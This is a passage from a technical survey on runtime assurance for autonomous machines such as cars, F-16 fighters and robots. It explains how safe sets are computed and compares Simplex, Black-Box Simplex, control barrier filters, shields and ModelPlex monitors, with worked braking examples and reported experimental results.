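For some systems, even unlimited computing power would not be enough to compute the fatal region. A *hybrid automaton* is a model that switches between modes and has continuous variables that change at different rates in each mode. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, give the example of a water tank whose level falls at 2 to 4 cm per second or rises at 1 to 3 cm per second, depending on a valve. Suppose the tank must never run dry and the valve takes 2 seconds to respond. The level can fall by as much as 8 cm in that time, so a draining tank with less than 8 cm of water is in a fatal state.

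Henzinger and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether it can reach a particular set of states. The problem is undecidable even for a machine with ordinary clocks and a single stopwatch, which is a clock that the machine can pause. Their proof shows that hybrid automata can simulate a simple computer with two counters. For instance, a clock reading of 2⁻ⁿ can represent a count of n. An algorithm for reachability could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

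Finding the fatal states is at least as hard as deciding reachability, because if a system has only one command available in each state, its starting state is fatal exactly when the system can reach harm.

The same paper gives an algorithm for a restricted class of hybrid automata. An automaton in this class must never compare two variables that follow different rules of change, and it must reset a variable whenever that variable's rule changes. The water tank doesn't qualify, because its level isn't reset when the valve turns.

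Despite the theorem, engineers can solve particular systems, such as the water tank. A clock that represents large counts as 2⁻ⁿ also needs unlimited precision, which no physical device has. For real machines, the number of variables is probably the more serious obstacle.

According to Sifakis, if the model of the environment is finite, an algorithm can compute a maximal controller, which includes every plan that meets the goals. If the model is infinite or too complex, such a controller cannot be written out, and there is no theoretical guarantee that a suitable plan exists. A thermostat needs only two modes, and an automatic train shuttle usually has an explicit controller for its safety properties, but a self-driving car has to plan as it drives.

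### Which errors are dangerous

Designers of complex systems therefore have to work with an approximate boundary. If it puts a recoverable state in the fatal region, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily and the system performs worse. Putting a fatal state in the safe set makes the system less safe, because the monitor can let the system enter that state. Designers who care about safety try to err only by treating recoverable states as fatal.

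Althoff, Althoff and colleagues report in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that the set of possible inevitable collision states in a crowd is often so large that a robot that avoids them all has to stop and wait in too many situations. They instead estimate the probability of a collision from each state and let the robot enter states where that probability is low enough.

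Probabilities would make a large difference in the car-following example. Suppose braking causes a skid once in 1,000 times, and steering out of a skid fails once in 1,000. The backward computation still classifies "close" as fatal, but a car that brakes there, and always slows once it is back in "cruise", has only a one-in-a-million chance of harm. Treating this state the same as a certain crash seems excessive. However, relaxing the rule is justified only if the probabilities are right, and skids in particular are likely to cluster on icy days.

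### Settling for a smaller safe set

Designers can look for a safe set with a simple shape, rather than the largest one. It must contain no harm states, and the system must never leave it under a particular controller.

Hobbs and colleagues give an example that amounts to an object that must stay within 1 m of a fixed point, move no faster than 1 m/s and accelerate at no more than 1 m/s². Their controller acts like a damped spring that pulls the object back to the point. If x₁ is the position and x₂ the velocity, a suitable set is the ellipse

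1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂² ≤ 1.

The controller steadily reduces the expression on the left, so an object that starts inside the ellipse stays there. A function that decreases in this way is a *Lyapunov function*. Checking whether a state is safe takes a few multiplications.

The largest safe set, which follows from the braking formula, has an area of about 3.7. The ellipse has an area of about 2.7, so it contains roughly three quarters of the largest safe set. The loss compounds as variables are added. If an object moved independently in three directions, with a separate ellipse for each, the combined set would contain about 42% of the largest safe set.

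For systems with polynomial equations, optimization software can search for such shapes automatically, with a moderate to large amount of computation. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these methods generally do not scale to complex systems with many variables, and that the sets they find can be much smaller than necessary.

### Checking only the backup manoeuvre

Another approach avoids describing the safe set at all. A system in operation only needs to know whether its current state is safe, and it can find out by simulating a planned backup manoeuvre from there. The state is safe if

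- the simulated trajectory satisfies the safety constraints throughout the next T seconds, and
- the trajectory ends in a *backup set*, a small set in which the system is known to be able to stay safely.

For a car, the backup manoeuvre might be full braking, and the backup set might contain the states in which the car has stopped in a suitable place. For a drone with twelve variables, a 5-second simulation in steps of a hundredth of a second calculates 500 states, whereas a grid would have 10²⁴ points. If the road becomes slippery, the car can lower the deceleration in its simulation, but designers would have to recompute a safe set they had computed in advance.

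The result depends on the choice of backup manoeuvre. In another of their examples, a vehicle moves at constant speed near a wall and its only backup is to circle in one direction. With a turning radius of 1 km, it needs 1 km of clearance if it is heading straight for the wall, but 2 km if it is travelling parallel to the wall and its backup turns towards the wall first. In the parallel case, turning away from the wall would be safe at any distance. A designer can avoid most of this extra distance by simulating both turns and accepting the state if either is safe, but this doubles the computation.

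The simulation can be dangerously wrong in two ways. First, it checks the trajectory only at separate moments, and the vehicle might break a constraint between them. Shorter steps or a small extra margin can deal with this. Second, its predictions can be wrong, which is harder to handle because prediction errors tend to grow with the length of the manoeuvre. A larger backup set allows a shorter simulation, but the designers have to find that set by one of the other methods. The approach also assumes that the vehicle can predict its surroundings for T seconds, so pedestrians are as much of a problem here as elsewhere.

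### Learned approximations

A neural network can represent V without a grid. In *DeepReach* (2021), Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin trained a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states. One of their problems, in which three vehicles avoid one another, has nine variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable would need 10¹⁸ points.

The network may classify unsafe states as safe or safe states as unsafe, and training does not guarantee otherwise. Albert Lin and Bansal proposed a correction in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2023). They sample states, simulate the learned controller from each one, and move the boundary inwards to allow for the errors they find. The result is a statistical certificate that, with high confidence, only a small share of the states inside the corrected boundary are unsafe.

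As with failure-free miles, the strength of this statement depends on the sample size. If engineers draw 3,000 fresh states at random from the corrected set and none leads to a crash, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the set is unsafe. To lower that limit to one in 100 million with the same confidence, they need about 300 million simulations without a crash.

But the probability of a crash depends on how often the car enters unsafe states, not just on what share of states are unsafe. Errors are likely to lie near the boundary, and a car whose primary controller drives aggressively will spend a lot of time there. If the unsafe 0.1% includes a common approach to a junction, the car could encounter it every day. The simulations also have any flaws in the model of the car, so a certificate can be statistically sound and still not apply on ice.

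Some researchers seek a proof that covers every state. *Certified Approximate Reachability* (2025) uses automated reasoning software to bound how far a network departs from the equation anywhere in a region. The safety certificates in the 2026 neural-network verification competition also covered whole regions, for systems with two to six variables. Grids become impractical at about six variables, so proofs do not yet handle much larger systems than grids do. For larger systems, the statistical methods offer a weaker guarantee.

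### Learning about fatal states without entering them

All these methods need a model of how the system behaves. Without one, the system has to learn from experience, but it can't learn which states are fatal by entering them.

A system can sometimes learn about the fatal region from a safe distance. Suppose a car doesn't know how slippery the road is, except that it can always brake at 1 m/s² or better. At 10 m/s it needs at most 50 m to stop, so it can safely test its brakes if the road is clear for 50 m. If it measures 5 m/s², it can calculate that it would need 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. This works because the same friction limits braking at both speeds.

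Alexander Hans and colleagues proposed a general method of this kind in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They define fatal transitions as those with a reward below a threshold. They give the learner a safety function, which estimates how dangerous an action is, and a backup policy, which leads back to familiar states. The learner tries an unfamiliar action only if its estimated danger is low enough. This is much like checking a backup manoeuvre, except that the estimates come from experience. The learner therefore needs some safe experience to begin with, and a danger unlike anything in that experience can still be fatal.

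Some dangers cannot be detected in advance. If one of 100 identical doors opens onto a lift shaft, a robot cannot tell which one it is, however careful it is. It has to leave the doors alone, take the risk or ask someone who knows.

Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell analyse the option of asking in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025). At each step the agent either acts or asks a mentor, and its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent aims to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a high average payoff but only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

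They prove that in general an agent must either ask for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in a standard sense, the agent can become nearly as safe as the mentor while the proportion of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. If the number of questions grew as the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 1,000 times in its first million steps but only 10,000 times in its first 100 million. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut and colleagues extend this kind of result to settings where an action can permanently change which states the agent can reach.

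The guarantee depends on the mentor knowing the answer and giving it in time. A warehouse robot can stop in front of an unfamiliar door and wait for a supervisor, but a car 2.5 seconds from an obstacle can't wait. It would have to recognise that it was entering unfamiliar territory and ask for help earlier, while it still had room to stop.

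## How runtime assurance methods keep a system out of fatal states

Once engineers know which states are safe, they need a mechanism that keeps the system in them. In runtime assurance, this mechanism sits between the primary controller and the machine and can change a command before the machine carries it out. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the mechanism must keep the system safe and, within that limit, should stay as close as possible to the primary controller's original command.

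The safety proof assumes so little about the primary controller that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that runtime assurance is not a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design, Simplex, was meant to make it safe to upgrade the software of factories and defence systems while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) illustrates the problem with an anecdote about a line manager who refuses a tested improvement to a production process because the last change to the control program had stopped the plant and cost thousands of dollars.

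The usual protection at the time was to run copies of the same program on several computers and let them vote. This doesn't protect against design errors, because every copy has the same ones. It also creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and nothing improves. If they upgrade two, those two outvote the old one even when the new version has a bug.

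Simplex instead uses two components that may behave differently as long as both meet the same requirements. Sha and colleagues compare them to an aircraft's pressurised cabin and its oxygen masks. The masks are less comfortable, but they also keep the passengers alive. Similarly, a simple controller that engineers understand well can back up a better one that they don't fully trust.

The 1995 report also divides a plant's states into three classes, 23 years before Sifakis did. Operational states are those the application needs, mishap states involve damage or injury, and hazardous states are everything else. These classes don't exactly match Sifakis's groups, because the hazardous class includes doomed states. For example, a car moving at 20 m/s toward an obstacle 20 m away is in a hazardous state by this definition, although it can no longer stop in time.

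Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) describe the standard form of Simplex in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*. Engineers certify the monitor and the backup controller in advance, but not the primary controller. One common version repeats these steps at every update:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state at the next update if the machine carries out this command.
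3. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the switch gives control to the backup.

In *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022) write this rule as

u_act = u_des if φ(x, u_des) ∈ C_S, and u_act = u_b otherwise.

Here u_des is the primary controller's command, u_b is the backup's command, u_act is the command the machine carries out, and φ(x, u_des) is the predicted next state.

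Suppose a car is 27.5 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s², and has a monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds. If the primary controller commands a constant speed, the car will be 25.5 m from the obstacle at the next check and need 25 m to stop, so the monitor allows the command. If the primary controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², the car will need about 25.8 m to stop but have only 25.5 m, so the backup controller brakes instead. A monitor without access to the command would have to assume the worst case and brake both times.

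The rule for switching back also matters. Suppose the primary controller in this car always commands full acceleration, and the monitor returns control as soon as a command passes the check. The car would brake hard for 0.3 seconds, accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then brake hard again. It would be safe but very unpleasant to ride in. A common remedy is to return control only after the primary controller's commands have been acceptable for some time. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, which tested Simplex on model racing cars, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) required 30 control periods, or 1.5 seconds.

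A system with several controllers may need to switch more than one to a backup. Phan and colleagues give the example of a rover that must never run out of power. When its battery gets low, the backup mission planner sends it to the last charging station it visited. This works only if the rover gets there within a certain energy budget, and only the backup navigation controller guarantees that it will. When one component switches to its backup, the other has to switch too. With n components there are 2ⁿ combinations of primary and backup controllers, so instead of handling each combination separately, Phan and colleagues give each component a contract that states what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees.

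### Whether Simplex shuts the system down

In Sifakis and Harel's runtime assurance design, the backup provides a minimal service until the primary controller has recovered and can resume control. They contrast this with Simplex, in which they say the system goes to a fail-safe state and shuts down.

In the early accounts of Simplex, the backup is a working controller rather than a mechanism that just shuts the system down. Sha and colleagues wanted upgrades with "negligible down-time", which would have been impossible if the factory stopped whenever new software failed. Online upgrades are also the subject of a 1998 paper by Danbing Seto, Bruce Krogh, Lui Sha and Alongkrich Chutinan, *The Simplex Architecture for Safe Online Control System Upgrades*. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, likewise describes Simplex as switching between a high-performance control subsystem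 and a high-assurance one.

Shutting down suits only machines that are safe when stopped. Sifakis and Harel have a stronger case for emphasising the return to normal operation, because summaries of Simplex usually give a rule for switching to the backup but often omit the rule for switching back.

### Checking the backup plan during operation

The hardest part of building a Simplex system is often proving that the backup works. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment.) Their system always stores a complete plan that it has already checked, and replaces it only with another plan that passes the same check. At each step:

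1. The primary controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with it.
3. The monitor checks that the whole sequence is *permanently safe*. This means that the system would stay safe while carrying out the sequence and while repeating the last command for ever afterwards, whatever disturbances the model allows.
4. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
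5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan, unless it is the only one left.

For example, suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop and is 30 m from an obstacle, and its primary controller always commands constant speed. The first proposed plan is to hold speed for 0.1 seconds and then brake until the car stops. Braking would begin 28 m from the obstacle, so the monitor accepts the plan. It also accepts the next plan, which would begin braking at 26 m, but rejects the third, which would begin braking at 24 m. The car then carries out the rest of the second plan, braking from 26 m and stopping 1 m short of the obstacle.

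Mehmood and colleagues prove safety by induction. If the system starts with a permanently safe plan and the monitor accepts only permanently safe plans, then the stored plan is always permanently safe, however often the primary and backup controllers are wrong. When the monitor accepts a later proposal, control returns to the primary controller automatically, with no waiting period.

A monitor that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this guarantee, but it would be useless. A second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the system always carries out the primary controller's commands. Those commands must always leave some permanently safe plan available, the backup must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every permanently safe plan. Real components will rarely meet these conditions perfectly, so the quality of the backup affects how often the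 system intervenes, but not whether it is safe.

In the first case study, simulated robots start around a circle of radius 10 units and cross to the opposite side, keeping more than 1.7 units apart. Mehmood and colleagues made the controllers unreliable by cutting short the calculations they use to choose commands. With seven robots, the backup proposed paths that crossed at step 11. The monitor rejected them, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten proposals, and all the robots still reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart.

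Each robot's plan ends with the robot drifting in a straight line that crosses no other robot's line. This is permanently safe on an endless empty plane but not in a warehouse with walls. Someone still has to define a safe ending for each kind of machine.

The second case study simulated F-16 fighters flying towards one another from points around a circle. The backup used neural networks derived from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, extended from two aircraft to many. The monitor required the aircraft to stay 1,500 ft apart.

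| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone let them get closer than even the 500 ft limit that defines a near collision. With four, the networks kept the aircraft safely apart but turned them much further off course than necessary. With 15, the aircraft under Black-Box Simplex flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

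These results show that unreliable controllers can form a safe system in simulation, but the results depend on the monitor's model being right. For the aircraft, the monitor checked a single predicted future for each plan, without allowing for wind or sensor errors. In one test with seven robots, the monitor did allow for such uncertainty and needed only about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

Computing time would be a bigger problem for the aircraft. The laptop simulated one F-16 at 55 times real speed. A quarter turn at the networks' strongest turn rate takes 30 seconds, so simulating it for all 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 8 seconds. The controllers choose a new command every 2 seconds. The aircraft could safely follow their stored plan in the meantime, but the monitor would need faster code or several processors to approve new proposals in time.

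### Tests on model racing cars

Musau and colleagues tested a different way of checking commands, in a simulator and on one-tenth-scale cars. Twenty times a second, the monitor takes the primary controller's command and computes a set of boxes that contain every position the car could reach in the next second if the command stayed the same. It does the same for the other cars, assuming they keep their speed and direction. If the car's boxes touch an obstacle, a wall or another car's boxes, the backup controller takes over.

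The monitor starts with a coarse calculation and refines it while time remains. The coarse calculation uses boxes that are larger than necessary, so stopping early may cause a needless intervention but doesn't miss a collision that the model predicts. With 25 milliseconds allowed for each check, the monitor missed its deadline in about 3% of checks in simulation and almost never on the car's own computer.

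Musau and colleagues simulated three primary controllers at different speeds, with and without obstacles on the track. The totals below are calculated from their published percentages and cover one-minute runs.

| Primary controller | Runs with a collision, without Simplex | Runs with a collision, with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
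| Neural network that steers from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

Overall, Simplex reduced the number of runs with a collision from 81 to 22, but it made the gap-following controller worse. At 0.5 m/s with two opponents, this controller had no collisions by itself and a collision in every run with Simplex.

The backup is a likely cause, because Musau and colleagues assumed, but did not prove, that it was safe. It was a slower version of the gap-following controller, limited to 0.3 m/s, and it stopped when an obstacle came within half a metre. The opponents were driving at 0.5 m/s, so a car that slowed down or stopped may have been in their way. Whatever the exact cause, switching to an unproved backup turned a safe run into a collision. Looking more than one second ahead eliminated the remaining collisions, but the backup then drove much more of the time.

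### Control barrier filters

Simplex either accepts a command or replaces it completely. A *control barrier filter* adjusts it by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. It uses a function h(x) that is zero on the boundary of the safe set and positive inside. On the boundary, h must not decrease, or the system would leave the set. But the boundary is infinitely thin, and a filter that acted only there would usually act too late. The filter therefore limits how fast h may fall as the boundary approaches:

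dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to what the primary controller wanted.

For the car approaching an obstacle, let h be the gap minus the stopping distance:

h = gap − v²/(2a).

If the car accelerates at u, the gap shrinks at the rate v and the stopping distance grows at the rate vu/a, so dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a). With the simplest choice, α(h) = h, the condition becomes

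u ≤ a(h/v − 1).

The filter lets through any acceleration up to this limit and reduces anything higher to the limit. At 20 m/s with brakes capable of 8 m/s², the limits are:

| Gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5 m | 27.5 m | 3 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 m/s² (full braking) |

Under this condition, h can at most decay exponentially towards zero, so it never becomes negative and the car never enters a fatal state. (A real filter updates its commands at intervals, so it needs a small extra margin.)

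The filter makes the smallest change at each moment, but it does not necessarily interfere least over a whole journey. It begins to restrict this car, which can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², when the gap is 52.5 m, whereas Simplex would allow full acceleration until about 28 m and then brake hard. Designers can make the filter intervene later by choosing a steeper α. With α(h) = 5h, the car can hold its speed until the gap is 29 m, but it then has to brake more abruptly.

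The method needs a well-chosen h. If a designer used the gap alone, dh/dt would be −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the condition wouldn't determine how hard the car must brake. Ravaioli and colleagues describe a standard solution, which is to apply the same kind of condition a second time so that the acceleration appears. With the simplest choices of α, this gives u ≤ gap − 2v. At 20 m/s and a gap of 25 m, the car would have to brake at 15 m/s², almost twice what its brakes can deliver. The designer therefore has to prove that the machine can always carry out the filter's commands.

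Ravaioli and colleagues provide software that calculates the derivatives automatically, which removes a tedious source of mistakes. The designer must still supply the model, the control limits and suitable safety constraints. A basic barrier filter needs no separate backup controller, because its condition determines which commands are safe. However, Mehmood and colleagues note that if no command satisfies the condition, or the software fails to find one, a filter without a stored plan has no fallback.

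### Shields for discrete decisions

Barrier filters suit commands that vary continuously, such as acceleration. A *shield* does the same job when the system chooses between separate actions. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced the term in *Shield Synthesis* (2015). Their algorithm builds a shield from a safety requirement, and the shield corrects the system's outputs whenever they would violate that requirement. To keep interference brief, one kind of shield returns control within k steps of an unavoidable correction, provided the system makes no further mistake in the meantime.

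The backward computation of the fatal region also identifies the safe commands in each state, so engineers can use it to build a shield. In the car-following model, for example, the shield would make the car slow down in the "cruise" state.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace an unsafe choice. Hobbs and colleagues describe the main alternative, changing the agent's objective so that it avoids risk. An agent penalized for crashing may still have to crash many times to learn what causes crashes, whereas a correct shield prevents them from the first attempt.

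If a shield corrects an agent's every mistake during training without any penalty, the agent may not learn to avoid those mistakes and would then be dangerous without the shield. The trainer can penalise the agent whenever the shield overrides it, but the safety guarantee still covers only the agent and shield together.

Shields depend on a model that includes everything relevant to safety, though it can leave out the rest. For a delivery robot, the model has to include which moves could lead to a collision, but it can omit which customer ordered the parcel. The computation still has to cover every combination of the relevant facts, so state explosion is a problem for shields.

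### Monitors derived from a proof

A safety proof about a model applies to the real machine only while the machine behaves like the model. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed *ModelPlex* (2014) to check this during operation. Engineers first prove that a model of the controller and its physical surroundings is safe. ModelPlex then turns the model into a formula that compares the states before and after a step and is true only if the model allows that step. It also proves that the formula is correct, so nobody has to rely on a programmer to translate the model into a monitor by hand.

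For the car proved safe earlier with an inductive invariant, one monitor would check the controller's decisions. At each step, the car must either brake fully or hold a speed from which it could still stop after one more interval. Any other command breaks the proof's assumptions, and the monitor replaces it with braking.

Another monitor would check the proof's physical assumptions, such as the car braking at 8 m/s². If 0.1 seconds of braking slows the car only from 20 to 19.5 m/s, it is braking at 5 m/s² and the proof no longer applies. Braking is still the best response, but it is no longer guaranteed to work. A car that first detects ice 26 m from an obstacle may already be in a fatal state. The physics monitor is most useful when it detects the problem during routine braking, when the car has plenty of room to stop.

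### What each method needs and guarantees

All five methods need a model of how the machine responds to commands, and all can fail if the sensors report the wrong state. They differ mainly in what engineers have to establish beforehand.

| Method | What engineers need beforehand | What happens to an unsafe command | What it guarantees, if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A safe set and a proved backup controller | The backup replaces it | The system stays in the safe set |
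| Black-Box Simplex | A correct plan checker and one safe starting plan | The last approved plan continues | The system stays safe even if both controllers are wrong |
| Control barrier filter | A function h for a safe set that the machine can always stay in | The nearest safe command replaces it | The system stays in the safe set |
| Shield | A finite model of everything relevant to safety | A safe action replaces it | The agent never violates the safety requirement |
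| ModelPlex | A safety proof of a model, and a fallback | The fallback replaces it | The proof applies to the real system while the monitors detect no deviation |

Black-Box Simplex requires the least proof in advance, but it needs the most computation during operation and a good way to recognise plans that remain safe indefinitely. A barrier filter or a shield can be very fast in operation because engineers have already found a safe set, which is the difficult part. For a car that can always stop, classic Simplex may be the most sensible choice, since its backup controller can be simple enough to prove correct.

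### Enforcing safety without stopping all progress

Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that if all a monitor can do is stop a system, it can enforce only safety properties, not liveness properties.

A monitor that can only stop a car can enforce "never enter the junction on a red light" by stopping the car before the line, but it can't enforce "eventually reach the destination", because stopping the car would prevent it from arriving.

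Even some safety properties can't be enforced this way. "Clear the junction within 20 seconds" is also a safety property, but a monitor that stops the car in the junction after 19 seconds guarantees that the car misses the deadline. Meeting a deadline requires a backup that can drive the car out and a monitor that hands over control early enough for the backup to do so.

Simplex can therefore enforce more than Schneider's monitors can, because its backup can take control of the system. Phan and colleagues use this for a rover that has to visit all its targets within a set time. They say Simplex has not traditionally handled this kind of requirement. If the backup needs ten minutes to visit the remaining targets, the monitor has to switch to it at least ten minutes before the deadline. This works only if the backup can complete the mission, and such a backup is much harder to build than one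 that just stops the rover.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the idea to driving. Its monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if it would endanger the car or make the mission impossible, for example by skipping a required checkpoint, entering a restricted area or using too much of a limited budget. Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor in a simulator by inserting such errors into the planner's commands.

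Over 108 runs, the car completed 44% of its missions both with no runtime assurance and with a version of Simplex that considered only driving safety. With the new monitor, it completed 73%. A simpler monitor that checked only whether the mission had already gone wrong detected problems in 41% of runs but did not raise the success rate, because it usually acted too late. Looking one step ahead raised the rate to 52%, and looking four steps ahead raised it to 72%.

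In all 30 unsuccessful runs, the monitor had already activated the fallback, so better detection alone would not have prevented the failures. The fallback mostly slowed the car and followed the lane, which wasn't enough to complete the mission. In 24 of those runs the car also failed a driving-safety requirement, so the method improved the odds of success but did not guarantee even safe driving.

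### What unnecessary interventions cost

A monitor can be safe and still make a system useless by intervening constantly. The experiments on model cars give some idea of how often monitors intervene unnecessarily. Without Simplex, the gap-following controller drove at 1 m/s among three opponents for ten one-minute runs and never collided. The monitor, which observed these runs without intervening, classified about 35% of the controller's commands as unsafe.

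Much of this caution comes from assuming that each command lasts for a full second. The controller chooses a new one every twentieth of a second, so it can steer towards a wall briefly and then turn away. Black-Box Simplex avoids the one-second assumption by checking a single command followed by a recovery. This helped in the four-aircraft test, where the aircraft passed 1,600 ft apart instead of making the much wider turns that the networks had commanded.

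Uncertainty about the machine also increases the number of interventions. Musau and colleagues measured how often the neural network kept control of the car as they widened the range of values that the monitor considered possible for the car's motor and other characteristics:

| Uncertainty about the car's characteristics | Network in control, exact position known | Network in control, position estimated |
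|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

With 45% uncertainty and an estimated position, a backup limited to 0.3 m/s almost always controlled the car. A designer who adds a large margin for every unknown may end up with a system that does little more than run its backup. Measuring the car's characteristics more accurately makes the car more useful without reducing safety.

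Tsai and Hariri measured needless intervention directly, as the share of workable commands that their monitor rejected when they had inserted no errors. This share ranged from 1% to 11%, depending on how far ahead the monitor checked. Their reported success rates are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each figure may come from as few as six runs, so the true rates could be quite different. Even a 1% share could be a nuisance in a system that makes a decision every second, since it would cause 36 needless interventions an hour.

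Needless interventions can also be dangerous. Hard braking for a shadow can cause a rear-end collision, and people who find a protective system annoying may switch it off.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used a runtime assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters since 2014. It protects pilots who are about to fly into the ground, often because they have lost consciousness or become disoriented. The pilot is the primary controller. Auto GCAS predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, compares it with a stored terrain map, and takes over when the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover.

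Hobbs and colleagues describe a recovery over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot flying at more than 400 knots passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 ft to less than 8,000 ft in under ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, ordered him three times over the radio to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

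No warning could have saved this pilot, because he couldn't respond to one. The system had to act by itself.

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked avoiding collisions third among their design priorities, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. Fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive towards the ground. A system that pulled up early would interrupt their missions, and pilots would learn to distrust it or turn it off. Auto GCAS therefore waits until a pilot still in control would almost certainly have acted. Waiting leaves less room for errors in the map or the predicted path, so the developers accepted that the system would not prevent every crash.

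The Air Force has credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. That is strong evidence that runtime assurance can work outside the laboratory, at least for a task that suits it. The ground doesn't move, the Air Force can map it in advance, and one manoeuvre recovers the aircraft from most dives. A car in city traffic can usually stop, but the vehicles and pedestrians around it move and can't be mapped in advance.

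## Whether danger is detected in time and a safe recovery exists

Auto GCAS saved an unconscious pilot because it had a map of the ground and pulling up was the right response. A car's safety mechanism often has to detect hazards that aren't on any map and find a response that works for the particular road and traffic.

### The time available

Suppose a system is heading for a fatal state and will enter it after a time t_F if nothing intervenes. Detection, isolation and recovery (DIR) all have to fit into that time:

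t_D + t_I + t_R < t_F.

Here t_D is the time it takes to notice the danger. t_I is the time it takes to isolate the faulty component, which for a car might mean cutting off a faulty planner so that it can't release the brakes. t_R is the time until the recovery action takes effect. It doesn't include the whole braking manoeuvre, because a car that starts braking hard enough in time never enters a fatal state.

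The car from the earlier examples is travelling at 20 m/s, and its brakes slow it by 8 m/s every second. If it is 45 m from an obstacle and holds its speed, it reaches the fatal boundary at 25 m after one second. A mechanism that needs 0.3 seconds to detect the obstacle, 0.05 seconds to cut off the planner and 0.15 seconds to build up brake pressure finishes with half a second to spare. If the gap is 30 m, the car reaches the boundary in a quarter of a second, so the same mechanism is too slow.

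ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, has a similar quantity called the *fault tolerant time interval*. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), this is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, and the vehicle's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that time. A safety manual from the chip maker Texas Instruments applies the same limit to the checks on a microcontroller. If the interval is 100 milliseconds and the chip needs 50 milliseconds to reach a safe state, a check every 60 milliseconds is too infrequent, because a fault just after one check could take 110 milliseconds to handle.

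It is hard to decide when the interval ends. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) says that the standard gives very little guidance on how to identify and divide the interval. The 2024 paper says that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

That judgement can matter a great deal. For the car 30 m from an obstacle, the interval is 1.5 seconds if an engineer treats the collision as the hazardous event, but only 0.25 seconds if the event is the moment when a collision becomes unavoidable. If a mechanism starts braking after one second, it meets the longer limit, but the car still crashes because the obstacle is then only 10 m away.

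The interval also starts with a fault, but many dangers on the road involve none. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) separates functional safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when everything works as designed. For example, a car working as designed can still pull out in front of a lorry. The timing condition applies to both kinds of danger, but when there is no fault, the interval starts when the situation on the road changes.

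### What delay and a wet road do to the recoverable states

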